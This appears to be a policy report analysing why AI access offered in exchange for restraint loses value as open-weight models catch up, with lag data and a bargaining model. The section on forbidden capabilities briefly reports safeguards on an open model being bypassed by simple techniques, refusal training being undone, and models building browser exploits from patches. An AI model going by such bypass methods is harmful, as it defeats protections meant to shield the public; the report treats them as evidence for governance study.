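# Lasting restraint for short-lived AI capability: the wasting-inducement problem in nonproliferation bargains

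## The bargain and the difficulty with it

In a nonproliferation bargain, states that lack a dangerous technology promise not to build the dangerous version, and states that have the technology help them with the useful version in return. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 is the standard example. Since about 2023, researchers, company heads and political leaders have proposed similar arrangements for artificial intelligence. The difficulty with these proposals is that a new and expensive AI capability soon becomes cheap, and often anyone can then download a model that has it. The promise not to build dangerous systems must last much longer than that to be worth having, but a state may see little reason to promise lasting restraint in return for something it could soon have for free.

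### The nuclear model

The idea of trading restraint for access goes back to President Eisenhower's "Atoms for Peace" speech to the UN General Assembly in December 1953. Hatz, in *Lessons for AI Governance from Atoms for Peace*, describes it as a grand bargain in which nations would accept international oversight and limits on weapons development in return for peaceful nuclear technology and expertise. The statute of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, requires it to spread the benefits of atomic energy and to ensure, so far as it can, that its help is not used for military purposes. The NPT made the trade a treaty obligation. States without nuclear weapons renounced them, and Article IV offered peaceful technology in return, with no fixed quantity or end date.

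Nuclear suppliers offered mostly physical goods, such as reactors and fuel, along with the training to use them. This assistance could also help too much. Asterisk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation* recounts how trade under Atoms for Peace sped up the spread of the physical ability to build a bomb. But a country that fell out with its suppliers could not download a reactor from someone else, as it might an AI model.

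Nuclear policy also supplies the word "inducement", which means what a state gets in return for accepting a limit on what it may build. An inducement need not be the technology itself. For example, Carnegie Endowment (2017) research suggested that the United States consider "buying out" its allies' sensitive nuclear programmes with political, economic and military assistance. The AI proposals mostly offer AI itself, and the difficulty begins with that choice.

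### What the AI proposals offer

Writing on AI governance often draws lessons from nuclear precedents. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that do so. Several propose some form of trade between leaders and laggards. Leaders are the states with access to the frontier (the most capable AI systems at a given time), and laggards are the states behind them that would have to hold back.

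*Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) proposes three commitments for member states. They would regulate frontier AI at home to a common standard aimed at catastrophic risks. They would share the benefits of safe systems, especially with members in the Global South. They would also coordinate to keep chips, cloud computing and high-risk models away from states that stay outside. A laggard that joins therefore gives up the freedom to build or host frontier systems on its own terms. In exchange, it could choose among subsidised access to frontier models, help adapting them to local needs, dedicated computing capacity to run them, training for its people, and cash.

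O'Keefe says explicitly that the sharing compensates states for the burdens of regulation and nonproliferation. He worries that a badly designed scheme would let a recipient leave the agreement and keep the computing power and model weights it had received. He also notes that China might offer members technology on looser terms. Such offers matter to the problem of cheap AI because the value of an American inducement depends on what else is available.

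Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes an International AI Agency with the same double task as the IAEA, backed by a Secure Chips Agreement. Members would export large quantities of the most advanced AI chips only to states that comply with the agency's safeguards. In return for accepting regulation, chip tracking and monitoring, the laggard would get the chips, along with the agency's help with skills, computing infrastructure and projects for the public good.

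Belfield argues that rapid depreciation, usually a worry, can help a supplier keep its leverage. Advanced chips are hard to stockpile because each generation is out of date within months or years, so a state that wants to compete at the frontier has to keep buying and the supplier always has something left to withhold. A subscription can therefore keep its influence on the recipient after a one-off gift would have lost it. The argument depends on frontier AI continuing to need ever more computing power, and Belfield says that his scenarios would be much less motivating if algorithms improved significantly or if developers learned to spread training over many sites. It also applies best to states with frontier ambitions, since a government content to run last year's model has less need of this year's chips.

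The most recent of these proposals, Stauffacher's *Sovereignty, Access, and Extreme Risks* (ICT4Peace Foundation, 2026), calls for a narrow binding agreement on loss of control over frontier systems and on the biological, cyber and military misuse of AI. The agreement would apply only above a threshold of computing power and demonstrated capability, and would leave nearly everything else to national governments. Stauffacher argues that "no binding regime on extreme risks will attract broad support" unless the same bargain includes access to AI, since most countries would otherwise think the leaders were trying to stop them from catching up. He treats Article IV as a model but also as a warning, because many in the Global South think the nuclear powers did less than they promised under it.

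The access Stauffacher describes would consist of help in adapting open models, shared regional computing centres, and public funding for open models such as Switzerland's Apertus. Part of this offer is already available to everyone because, as he notes, some of the best Chinese models are open-weight and any government can adapt them. But governments cannot get the computing centres or the funding just by waiting.

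Other writers give the inducement a secondary role. Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager propose an "NPT+", which Hatz describes as combining limited proliferation of advanced AI with norms of use and benefit-sharing. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of treaty proposals, lists distributing AI resources as a way to attract states that are not at the forefront.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) goes much further on restraint. It proposes a coalition, led by the United States and China, that would prohibit the largest training runs, potentially for decades. The coalition would draw in other countries partly by offering security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses, with sanctions as the fallback. It would also prohibit concentrations of chips equivalent to more than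 16 Nvidia H100s outside monitored facilities. If the coalition could enforce that limit, it would make access scarce and membership more valuable.

These periods of restraint would run for decades, while the advantage offered in exchange may last only months. Wasil (2024), in *Do We Want an "IAEA for AI"?*, imagines a joint international laboratory having 10, 30 or 50 years to learn how to build superintelligent systems safely, though he does not want a permanent halt. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, puts the American lead over China, the next closest state, at around seven months.

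### The case against the comparison

The guest commentary *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (AI Frontiers, 2025) rejects the nuclear model. It describes the nuclear regime as an export cartel, which works only while its members control something that nobody else can get without them. It argues that AI has no counterpart to plutonium, because smugglers move chips, China can in time learn to make them, and better algorithms reduce the need for them. It adds that a state either has the bomb or does not, whereas AI's usefulness rises by degrees, so a slightly older open model may be enough for most business and military purposes. Belfield would reply that the supply chain for advanced chips is more concentrated than the one for nuclear goods, with only one to three companies at many steps. Both claims can be true, because chips may stay hard to get while the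 models trained on them become easy to get. An offer of models would then be a much weaker inducement than an offer of chips.

### "Benefit sharing may be redundant"

The closest statement of the problem in this literature is a short passage in *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning et al., 2025), a report from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI). The report uses "benefit sharing" for any effort to help people in other countries gain from AI, economically or otherwise, and to gain sooner. The first of five challenges it lists is that benefit sharing "may be redundant", because markets could spread AI widely and quickly without a special programme.

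Their evidence dates from early 2025. People in more than 150 countries had downloaded open language models such as Meta's Llama 2 hundreds of millions of times. The price of using leading models through their developers' interfaces had fallen, and so had the computing power needed for a given level of capability. They wrote that most of the world could use freely downloadable models near the frontier.

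They also gave figures that point the other way. A million input tokens and a million output tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one) on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an advanced model at the time, cost about $18, roughly 9% of monthly GDP per person in India and 17% in Ethiopia. About a third of the world's population had no reliable internet access. The prices are now well out of date, but the connectivity problem is slower to change, and it is a reason not to take "for nothing" too literally. A free model is of little use to a clinic with no electricity, and a leader who pays for the power line is offering something the market may not.

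Dennis and colleagues raise redundancy as a question about distribution. If the aim is for poor countries to benefit from AI, redundancy would be good news, since the benefits arrive anyway. Redundancy does the most damage to another use of benefit sharing discussed in the same report, in which leaders make access conditional on joining safety agreements. A negotiator who offers what the other side will get regardless has nothing to bargain with. Open release can have this effect even when its purpose is generous. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) counts benefit-sharing and the diffusion of power among the advantages of releasing weights, but leaders cannot make a benefit conditional on joining an agreement once everyone has received it.

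"Wasting inducement" is a descriptive label for an offer that loses its value in this way. It is modeled on the accounting term "wasting asset" and does not seem to be an established term in the nuclear or AI literature.

### Terms, and three questions

An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that users can run such a model on their own machines and adapt it without paying for training, which costs hundreds of millions of dollars for leading models. The lag is the time from when a capability first appears at the frontier to when it appears in an open-weight model.

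The exclusive benefit is what the inducement gives a state beyond what it could get without signing. Suppose a health ministry values a leader's model at 100 a year and can already get a free model worth 80. The exclusive benefit is 20. When a free model of equal quality appears, the exclusive benefit falls to zero, although the ministry values the leader's model as much as before. How fast this happens depends on what the leader has promised. A fixed package is an inducement defined once, such as a named model or a particular set of chips. Renewed access is defined relative to the frontier, so its content changes as the frontier does.

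A state will sign only if the whole deal, over its expected life, is worth more to it than staying out. Earlier benefits count for more, which economists express with a discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that says how much a benefit next year is worth compared with the same benefit now. At 0.9, a benefit of 100 next year counts as 90 today. A large early benefit may therefore be enough to get a signature even if little follows it. The state may also have reasons to sign that are unrelated to the inducement, such as fear of sanctions or of dangerous AI.

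The staying condition is that, at each later date, keeping to the deal must be worth more to the state than leaving it. This is harder to meet, because by then the state has already had the early benefits and can lose only the remaining ones. Leaving may be legal. Finke examined a set of arms-control and environmental treaties, including the NPT, and found that they contain little about when their purpose is fulfilled and mainly set out how a state may withdraw. In the agreement he has in mind, signatories cannot switch off each other's AI infrastructure, and the main penalty for a violation is damage to a state's reputation. He adds that reputation is especially valuable if states with and without advanced AI continue to gain from trade with each other, which he regards as uncertain.

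Renewed access would address much of the worry about depreciation, but it requires the leader to hand over something valuable every year, even when it would rather not. Dennis and colleagues warn that leading states could renege, and that a country that had planned around the promised benefits could then be worse off than before. They expect recipients to be sceptical, and cite the longstanding UN target for rich countries to give 0.7% of national income in aid, which only a handful meet. Political scientists call this a commitment problem, in which a deal both sides want fails because one of them would later gain by breaking it and nobody can enforce it. The leader faces the same problem if the laggard can leave once the offer is out of date.

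## How quickly a given AI capability becomes cheap or free

The benefit of exclusive access to an AI capability declines as equally good open-weight models are released and as such models become cheaper to use or train. Researchers have measured both trends, and for most capabilities the decline takes less than a year.

### The lag between closed and open models

Between 1 January and 28 May 2026, the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by four months on average, according to the research organisation Epoch AI. People can use closed models only through the developer's own service. Epoch AI measures capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks (standard tests for AI models) into one score. The average gap was 8 points (90% confidence interval 7 to 11), roughly the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which came out more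 than eight months apart.

To compute the lag, the researchers take each day in the period and find the open-weight model with the highest score so far. They then find the last date on which the leading closed model was not significantly better than that open model. The time since that date is the lag for the day, and the published figure is the average over all days. Because the scores are uncertain, the researchers resample the benchmark results many times and recalculate the index each time. They count an open model as having caught up if it beats the closed one in at least 5% of these resamples, so a model that is probably a little worse can still pass. If the open model's own score has to be higher than the closed model's, the lag grows from four months to six.

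*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 3 December 2026) has the newest figures. It uses a different measure, the Progress Index of the testing firm Artificial Analysis, and a simpler rule. For each major open release, Raschka counts the days from when a publicly available closed model first scored as high to when the open model's weights became public. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November. Its predecessor, Kimi K3, had been 95 days behind, DeepSeek-R1 130 days and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B 71 days.

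The lag grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open model. By 3 December Kimi K3.1 Pro was still the best one available, so its lag had reached 93 days. A state that relies on free models gets improvements in jumps, sometimes months apart. It also depends on a few leading companies, most of them Chinese, continuing to publish their weights. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind on the same date, about three months further back than Kimi. If the Chinese companies stopped releasing weights, an American offer would lose its exclusive benefit much more slowly, but Washington does not control that.

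### Why the estimates differ

Estimates of how far GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, trails closed models range from 3.4 to seven months, depending on the test. *How far behind is open-source AI?*, by the GitHub user yaroslavvb (2026), puts it 3.4 months behind, level with OpenAI's GPT-5.4, on an Artificial Analysis index. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, the first closed model to score as high was Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released seven months earlier. For hacking, the UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts GLM-5.2 about four months behind on short, specific tasks and just under seven months behind on long simulated attacks.

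Comparisons across several years are harder still. yaroslavvb warns that an index built on today's hard tests gives all 2023 models low scores and ranks them unreliably. SemiAnalysis' *are open models catching up* deals with this by using tests from each period and setting the best result of the time to 100. On that scale, Llama 2 70B scored 39.9 in 2023 against 75.7 for GPT-3.5 Turbo, and open models did not close the gap until July 2024. On the Epoch index, the same Llama model and the June 2023 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo both scored about 113. The choice of tests therefore determines whether open models appear to have taken a year to catch up or to have caught up at once.

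Epoch AI notes that open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests, whose questions are unpublished, and thinks it plausible that their developers work harder at raising scores on public ones. It adds that closed laboratories do not always release their strongest models. Both points suggest that the true lag is longer than four months. UK AISI notes that its own hacking tests are biased towards overstating the lag, because it made no special effort to get the best out of the open models.

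A free model can also match an earlier model and still trail the current best one. When GLM-5.2 equalled a model from 3.4 months earlier, it scored 51 on yaroslavvb's chosen index, while the best closed model at the time scored 60. Raschka's figures for 3 December are 337 for Kimi K3.1 Pro and 368 for the leader, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. The top score on Epoch AI's index has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so an average gap of 8 points equals about seven months of progress at that pace. The time lag behind earlier models is the right measure for a fixed package because it shows how soon a free model will equal the one a state received, but today's gap matters more for renewed access.

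The studies also disagree about the trend. yaroslavvb finds a lag of nearly 10 months in December 2024, which later shrank to between 2 and 3.5 months. UK AISI measured a lag of 6 to 10 months on hacking through most of 2025 and 4 to 7 months in mid-2026. Epoch AI found an average lag of 3 months for January 2023 to October 2025, and its later estimate is slightly higher, at 4 months. A negotiator could reasonably plan for a lag of 3 to 7 months, but should not count on it getting longer or shorter.

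### Prices, hardware and the cost of training

An open-weight model is free to download but not to run. Moonshot's Kimi K3, for example, has nearly 3 trillion parameters and needs a rack of data-centre hardware. A capability therefore becomes free in two stages, first for those with large servers and later for anyone with a good desktop computer. On the second stage, Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025) reports that the best open models that fit on a consumer graphics card trail the frontier by a year or less on several measures, including GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and LMArena, which ranks models by users' votes. Epoch AI published that finding in August 2025, according to its list *Open-weight models*.

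States that cannot run models themselves can pay for them by the token, and the price of a given level of performance has also fallen quickly. Epoch AI found that it dropped more than tenfold between April 2023 and March 2025, though the drop varied between tasks. At the prices in Willison's *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026), a million input tokens and a million output tokens together cost $12 on that model. Dennis and colleagues gave a figure of $18 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which is far less capable. Kimi also costs half as much per token as Claude Opus 5.5, although Willison reports that it scored 55 on the Artificial Analysis index, against 58 for Opus.

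UK AISI compared the costs of pairs of models on hacking tasks that both models always solved. Claude Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 a task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12. The relative difference was much larger for an older pair, in which Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 a task and DeepSeek V4-Pro, released five months later, cost 28 cents. These figures use the developers' advertised prices, and a government that ran the models on its own machines might pay more or less.

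Training is also getting cheaper, which matters to a state that would rather build a model than download one. Epoch AI estimates that better techniques and data make a model of a given quality about three times cheaper to develop each year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) puts many benchmarks on a single scale and estimates that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year, so a developer next year could reach this year's result with a sixth of the computing power. After three years, the saving is 27-fold at the slower rate and 216-fold at the faster one. Neither estimate includes savings from cheaper chips.

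### Why the leader can stay ahead while its offer wastes

Laggards may not catch up for good even if training keeps getting cheaper. Pilz, Heim and Brown explain why in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023), which separates two effects of cheaper and more efficient compute. The access effect is that more actors can afford to train a model to a given level. The performance effect is that every actor, including the one with the most to spend, can get a better model for the same money.

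A made-up example shows how the two work together. Suppose that reaching a certain level takes 900 units of compute, and that efficiency triples every year. The leader has 900 units, a second country has 300 and a third has 100. This year only the leader can reach the level. Next year it takes 300 units, so the second country can reach it too, and the year after that it takes 100, so the third can. By then, the leader's 900 units can do what 8,100 could at the start, which may be enough for capabilities that nobody had before. Pilz, Heim and Brown conclude that large investors in compute will tend to discover new capabilities first, and may keep their advantage even while older capabilities spread.

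The example holds everyone's budget constant, but the largest cloud companies are increasing their budgets. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that their capital spending has quadrupled since GPT-4's release and is on course for $770 billion this year. Tests of the newest models also fit the theory. UK AISI built a simulated network called Zero Energy, with stronger defences than its earlier networks and no deliberately planted way in. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models broke into it in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol, from July, failed in every attempt.

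Epoch AI's dated scores for individual models show the effect on a fixed package. Suppose that in November 2025 a leader had offered a state permanent access to Gemini 3 Pro, then the top model on the index. The table gives that model's lead over the best open-weight model, in index points, at later dates. The last column gives the lead of whichever closed model was best at each date.

| Date | Best open-weight model | Advantage of Gemini 3 Pro | Advantage of the best closed model |
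|---|---|---|---|
| 18 November 2025 | Kimi K2 Thinking | 7 | 7 |
| 27 January 2026 | Kimi K2.5 | 5 | 7 |
| 20 April 2026 | Kimi K2.6 | 2 | 8 |
| 16 June 2026 | GLM-5.2 | 1 | 10 |
| End of July 2026 | Kimi K3 | none | 5 |

The package lost its whole advantage in a little over eight months. The scores are uncertain by two or three points each way, so the advantage may have gone by April. The best closed models were never less than 5 points ahead, so a state with renewed access would have kept a lead throughout.

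Index points only roughly indicate what a model is worth to a government. According to the newsletter Interconnects, the cost of a task falls enormously once an open model can do it, while the best closed models keep making more valuable tasks possible. A ministry that wants to design drugs or defend its networks therefore has more reason to pay for the latest model than one that mainly translates documents.

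### What loses value slowly

Large-scale computing capacity holds its value better than any particular model, because a state can use it to run whichever model is best at the time. In an analysis that *The Epoch Brief* summarises, Luke Emberson and Jaime Sevilla estimate that the number of tokens the world's chips can produce is growing three- to fourfold a year, while demand for tokens is growing about tenfold. If they are right, a state that waits for cheap models may have nowhere to run them, and a leader who offers guaranteed capacity offers something scarce.

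A given set of chips does age, however. Epoch AI found that the total computing power of Nvidia's installed chips doubles every ten months, and that new flagship chips make up most of the total within three years of their release. At that rate, the share of the world's computing power held by a recipient that added no chips would halve every ten months. The chips would still run models for years, so they would lose value for competing at the frontier much sooner than for providing public services.

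Electricity supply becomes outdated even more slowly. A power station or grid connection can serve several generations of chips and, unlike a model, cannot be downloaded. Skills also last, since engineers who have learned to adapt one model for a country's hospitals can adapt the next. However, they may emigrate, and a leader that trains them cannot take the training back if the state later leaves the bargain. This benefits the state but gives the leader less to withhold. The same engineers and data centres could also help the state build the systems it has promised not to build.

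Access to models that laboratories keep to themselves is another asset that the market does not supply. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which could build complete software exploits (working attacks on a flaw) without human help. Instead of selling it to everyone, the company gave access to selected defenders of important software. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), written by Anthropic employees, reports that these defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities, but that their head start lasted only about five months before an open-weight model had similar abilities. Flaws repaired in that time stay repaired, so early access can give a state a lasting benefit even if similar models soon become available to others.

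### The forbidden capability gets cheaper too

Whatever makes useful AI capabilities cheap also makes dangerous ones cheap. Hacking is the best-documented case, because several government and private groups regularly test AI for it. It also matters to the bargain because Stauffacher's proposed agreement covers cyber misuse.

Z.ai's GLM-5.3 was the open-weight model that ended Anthropic's head start. Fasano and colleagues found that simple techniques bypassed its safeguards 64% to 100% of the time in simulated attacks, while the same techniques failed against Anthropic's own protected models. Anthropic sells closed models and has an interest in that comparison, but other evaluators agree about how capable GLM-5.3 is. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had already judged it the most capable open-weight model for cyber operations. Barry's October 2026 study for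 Epoch AI, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, also ranks it first among open models and puts it six to seven months behind the closed frontier.

When programmers fix a flaw in a browser, the corrected code is often public before users receive the update, so an attacker can study the fix to find the flaw. Lee (2026) reports in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* that GLM-5.3 used such fixes to build working attacks on six Firefox releases, for roughly $1,000 each. The attacks required only one click from the victim.

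Moonshot's Kimi models show how quickly the availability of an AI capability can change, even when the developer tries to slow it down. When UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3's cyber capabilities in July 2026, it scored 32.2% overall, against an average of 76.2% for the top American models (Shen, 2026, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). One benchmark gives a model a known vulnerability and checks whether it can build a complete exploit (NIST, 2026, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*). At that point, a leader could have argued that dangerous hacking ability was still largely out of reach for anyone relying on open models.

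Three months later Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro and said it had removed material related to cyberattacks from the training data so that the open release would not extend what free models could do. On Moonshot's in-house test of exploiting real software flaws, K3 had solved 33.3% of the tasks, the new model solved 81%, and a version trained without the removals solved 90.5% (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*). The removals lowered the score by 9.5 percentage points, much less than the model's gain of nearly 48 points over K3, probably because much of the skill comes from general programming ability, which no developer wants to remove. DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, another open model, scored 85.7% on the same test, so a state that found Kimi too restricted could have used that.

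Once a model's weights are public, nobody can take them back. UK AISI points out that the developer also loses the ability to monitor the model's users and ban some of them. Users can also often undo the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests. This creates a gap in a nonproliferation bargain, because a state that has promised not to *develop* automated hacking tools can still download them. If it keeps to the spirit of its promise, it gives up something its neighbours can get more cheaply every year.

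Restraint is easier to preserve if it applies to the largest training runs, as in the proposal by Scher and colleagues, rather than to a named skill. The performance effect limits such runs to the few actors with enough chips. But a fixed limit on computing power weakens as efficiency improves. If efficiency improves threefold a year, then in three years a developer just under the limit could train a system that would take 27 times as much compute today. To keep dangerous systems out of reach, the coalition would have to keep lowering the limit, and the laggards would have to give up more each time.

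## What a shrinking benefit can buy: the arithmetic of signing and staying

This report's own small model illustrates how much a leader would have to offer before a laggard promised restraint, and how long the offer would then keep the laggard to its promise. The numbers are round to make the arithmetic easy to follow and do not describe any real state.

Each year of restraint, the state gives up an amount c, which is whatever it could have gained from the forbidden systems in money, security or prestige, minus what it would have spent on building them. In return it receives an exclusive benefit worth b in the first year. The benefit keeps a fraction r of its value each year, so it is worth br in the second year and br² in the third. If r is 1, the benefit never shrinks, as with renewed access that works perfectly, and if r is 0.25, it loses three-quarters of its value every year. The discount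 factor, d, is 0.9 unless stated otherwise. *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (Fearon 1998) uses about the same rate in an example where leaders discount future payoffs by 10% a year.

### The price of a permanent promise

Suppose that a state that signs can never leave. It then has to weigh all the future benefits against all the future costs. The costs are c this year, 0.9c next year, 0.81c the year after and so on for ever, which adds up to c/(1 − d), or 10c. The benefits lose value both because they come later and because they shrink, and they add up to b/(1 − dr). The signing condition is therefore:

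b/(1 − dr) ≥ c/(1 − d)

With r at 0.25, the benefits add up to only about 1.3b, so b must be at least 7.75c. The table gives the minimum b at other rates. Its last two columns are for a state that can leave at any time.

| Fraction of value kept each year (r) | First-year benefit that buys a permanent promise | How long a state free to leave would stay for that benefit | First-year benefit that keeps a free state for ten years |
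|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1c | indefinitely | 1c |
| 0.9 | 1.9c | 7 years | 2.6c |
| 0.5 | 5.5c | 3 years | 512c |
| 0.25 | 7.75c | 2 years | 262,144c |

A package containing only Gemini 3 Pro, which lost its lead within nine months, would shrink even faster, with an r of about zero. The state would then need 10c in the first year to compensate it for all its future restraint.

A more patient state needs a larger benefit to sign, because the benefit soon runs out and the state cares more about the years of restraint that follow. With r at 0.25, a state with a discount factor of 0.8 would sign for 4c, but one with a discount factor of 0.95 would need just over 15c. Political scientists usually expect patience to help cooperation, because a patient state has more to lose if a deal collapses. Fearon accepts this but argues that patience also makes states bargain harder, since better terms are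 worth more to them if the terms will last.

Several of America's European allies objected to a permanent treaty during the NPT negotiations. According to Onderco, in *Networked Nonproliferation*, the American draft of 1965 and the Soviet draft of 1967 both had no end date. A German official worried that the treaty would make it harder for German industry to keep up with modern technology. The Swiss thought an unlimited commitment hardly conceivable in a field that was changing so quickly and unpredictably. The negotiators settled on an initial term of 25 years. By 1995 the European allies no longer opposed a permanent treaty, which Onderco attributes partly to American military assistance and security guarantees. A guarantee keeps its value for as long as the guarantor stands by it, but access to a named AI model loses value even if the supplier keeps providing it.

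### What keeps a state that can leave

A state that can leave freely compares each year's benefit with that year's cost. Because the benefit only falls, a state that loses by staying this year would also lose in every later year, so it has no reason to wait. The staying condition, counting the first year as year 0, is that in every year t:

b × rᵗ ≥ c

The discount factor has dropped out, so a patient state leaves on the same date as an impatient one.

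If r is 0.25, a first-year benefit of 20c is far more than the 7.75c that would secure a permanent promise. But the benefit is worth 20c, 5c, 1.25c and about 0.31c in the first four years, so the state leaves at the start of the fourth. Doubling the first-year benefit to 40c would not keep the state in for another year. Keeping it in for ten years would take a first-year benefit of about 262,000c, because the benefit falls to a quarter of its value nine times before the tenth year begins.

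A state that is free to leave will sign for any first-year benefit above c, because it can take the benefit and then leave. An offer just over c therefore gets the leader one year of restraint. A state that cannot leave requires a much larger benefit, but its restraint lasts. With a first-year benefit of 20c and an r of 0.25, the deal is worth about 22.8c to a state that can leave and 15.8c to one that cannot. The right to leave is therefore worth about 7c to the state, and a leader that wants to remove it should expect to offer more in return.

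In Fearon's model, states that expect no agreement to be enforceable have no reason to bargain seriously and may accept any terms without intending to keep them. If an AI agreement were easy to leave, a long list of signatories would therefore be weak evidence of restraint.

Negotiators of other treaties face a similar choice about how easy to make leaving. Helfer (2005), in *Exiting Treaties*, argues that easy exit encourages more states to ratify and may let them promise more. But it tempts them to leave when keeping their promises becomes inconvenient, and makes their partners less willing to invest in the deal. If leaving is too hard, states may never reach agreement, or they may break the treaty when complying becomes unexpectedly burdensome.

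International law rarely binds a state to a treaty permanently. Helfer cites the 1934 treaty on the American lease of Guantánamo Bay, which Cuba cannot end alone, as a rare example of a treaty that expressly rules out withdrawal. Most arms-control treaties allow withdrawal only in particular circumstances but let the withdrawing state decide whether they exist. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties presumes that a state cannot withdraw from a treaty that has no withdrawal clause. The UN Charter has no such clause, yet Indonesia left the United Nations in 1965 and rejoined within a few years.

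The Vienna Convention also lets a state leave after a fundamental change of circumstances, but only if the parties did not foresee the change. A laggard could hardly use this rule to escape an AI bargain, since the parties would know that the models on offer would soon be out of date. But a notice period would not keep it in the bargain for long. Finke recommends four months for an agreement on frontier AI, partly because the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about that long. A state that can predict when its benefit will fall below its costs can give notice four months before that date.

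Some bargains of this kind have lasted. *The Theory of Butter-for-Bombs Agreements* (Spaniel, 2019) models deals in which one state makes concessions so that another will not build nuclear weapons. *Explaining Butter for Bombs Agreements* (Duck of Minerva, 2012), a blog post on this work, says the restrained state honours the deal because it receives something in every period and avoids the cost of building the weapons. The post names Libya, South Korea and Australia as successes. In the model here, r is close to 1 in such deals and the cost of building keeps c low. A wasting AI package does not provide that steady benefit, and cheaper training reduces the cost of building.

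### Benefits the leader cannot take back

Benefits that a state can keep after leaving, which O'Keefe worried about, help to obtain a signature but don't give the state a reason to stay. Suppose the package also includes know-how worth 0.5c a year, which the state keeps even if it leaves. For a state that can never leave, this offsets half the cost of restraint, and with r at 0.25 the price of a permanent promise falls from 7.75c to about 3.9c. But a state deciding whether to leave will have the know-how either way, so it doesn't affect the decision. The state with a first-year benefit of 20c still leaves at the start of the fourth year.

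Weights and installed chips work the same way unless the leader can switch them off. They may even make the state leave sooner, because they raise c if they help it build the forbidden systems.

*The Time Structure of Self-Enforcing Agreements* (Ray, 2002) studies deals that one party can abandon at any time. In one example, a lender makes loans that no court can force the borrower to repay. The borrower uses each loan to produce something, and can then either repay or keep everything and end the relationship. It will repay only if continuing to borrow is worth more than what it could keep now plus what it could earn elsewhere later. A larger loan therefore makes default more tempting, and the borrower's hope of future loans protects the lender.

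Ray proves that every efficient agreement of this kind eventually reaches the terms that are best for the party that could walk away, so that party's rewards tend to come late. In the lending example, unless the borrower gets its best terms from the start, the loans begin small and grow. The benefit of an AI package defined once is instead largest in the first year. A leader that followed Ray's pattern would give little at first and more later, but the laggard would have to trust the leader to deliver.

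### A penalty for leaving

Now suppose that a state that leaves pays a penalty p every year afterwards, through sanctions, lost trade or damage to its reputation. The staying condition becomes:

b × rᵗ + p ≥ c

Once the benefit has gone, only the penalty p keeps the state in the deal. In the example with a first-year benefit of 20c and an r of 0.25, the state still leaves at the start of the fourth year if the penalty is 0.5c. A penalty of 0.9c keeps it in for one more year, and a penalty of c keeps it in for ever, even if the leader gives it nothing more. The inducement may still be necessary to get the state to sign, but after a few years it does almost nothing to keep the state in the deal.

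Evidence on the size of such penalties is limited. Schmidt's *Damaged Relations* examined 222 cases in which a country was the first to leave a multilateral treaty, and compared how often other states ratified agreements with that country before and after it left. Over the following seven years, the treaty's other members ratified 7.9% fewer agreements with it, while states outside the treaty showed no similar change. The decline extended to agreements on other subjects when the abandoned treaty concerned security or economics, and an AI bargain would probably concern both.

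A fall of 7.9% does not translate into a multiple of c, but it seems small compared with the value a government might place on advanced AI. The penalty may also fade. If it lasted only seven years, it would have to be about 1.9c a year to keep a state in the agreement once its benefit had disappeared.

On the other hand, states seldom leave treaties. Schmidt counted 572 unilateral exits between 1945 and 2010, against 74,255 ratifications. This may mean that leaving costs more than the 7.9% suggests, or that most treaties ask states to do little they would not do anyway. Fearon similarly argues that states tend to bargain seriously only over deals they expect to be able to enforce, so the record contains few of the difficult cases.

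### What the model leaves out

The model assumes that everyone knows how fast the benefit will shrink. Suppose instead that the benefit is equally likely to keep 90% of its value each year or only 10%. A state that could never leave, and that cared only about the average outcome, would need about 3.1c to sign. It would need 5.5c if it knew that the benefit would halve each year. The uncertain benefit can start lower because in the good case it lasts for many years. A cautious government might care more about the bad case, in which it would need 9.1c. Koremenos (2005), in *Contracting around International Uncertainty*, tested a related idea on a random sample of agreements and found that states were more likely to limit an agreement's duration when they faced more uncertainty and were more averse to risk.

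The cost of restraint can also change. If it doubled every year from c, the state that received 20c in the first year would leave at the start of the third, when its benefit would be 1.25c and its cost 4c. Something like this could happen if a coalition had to keep lowering its limit on training runs. The cost could fall if the state could download the forbidden capability, but the leader would then get little from the promise.

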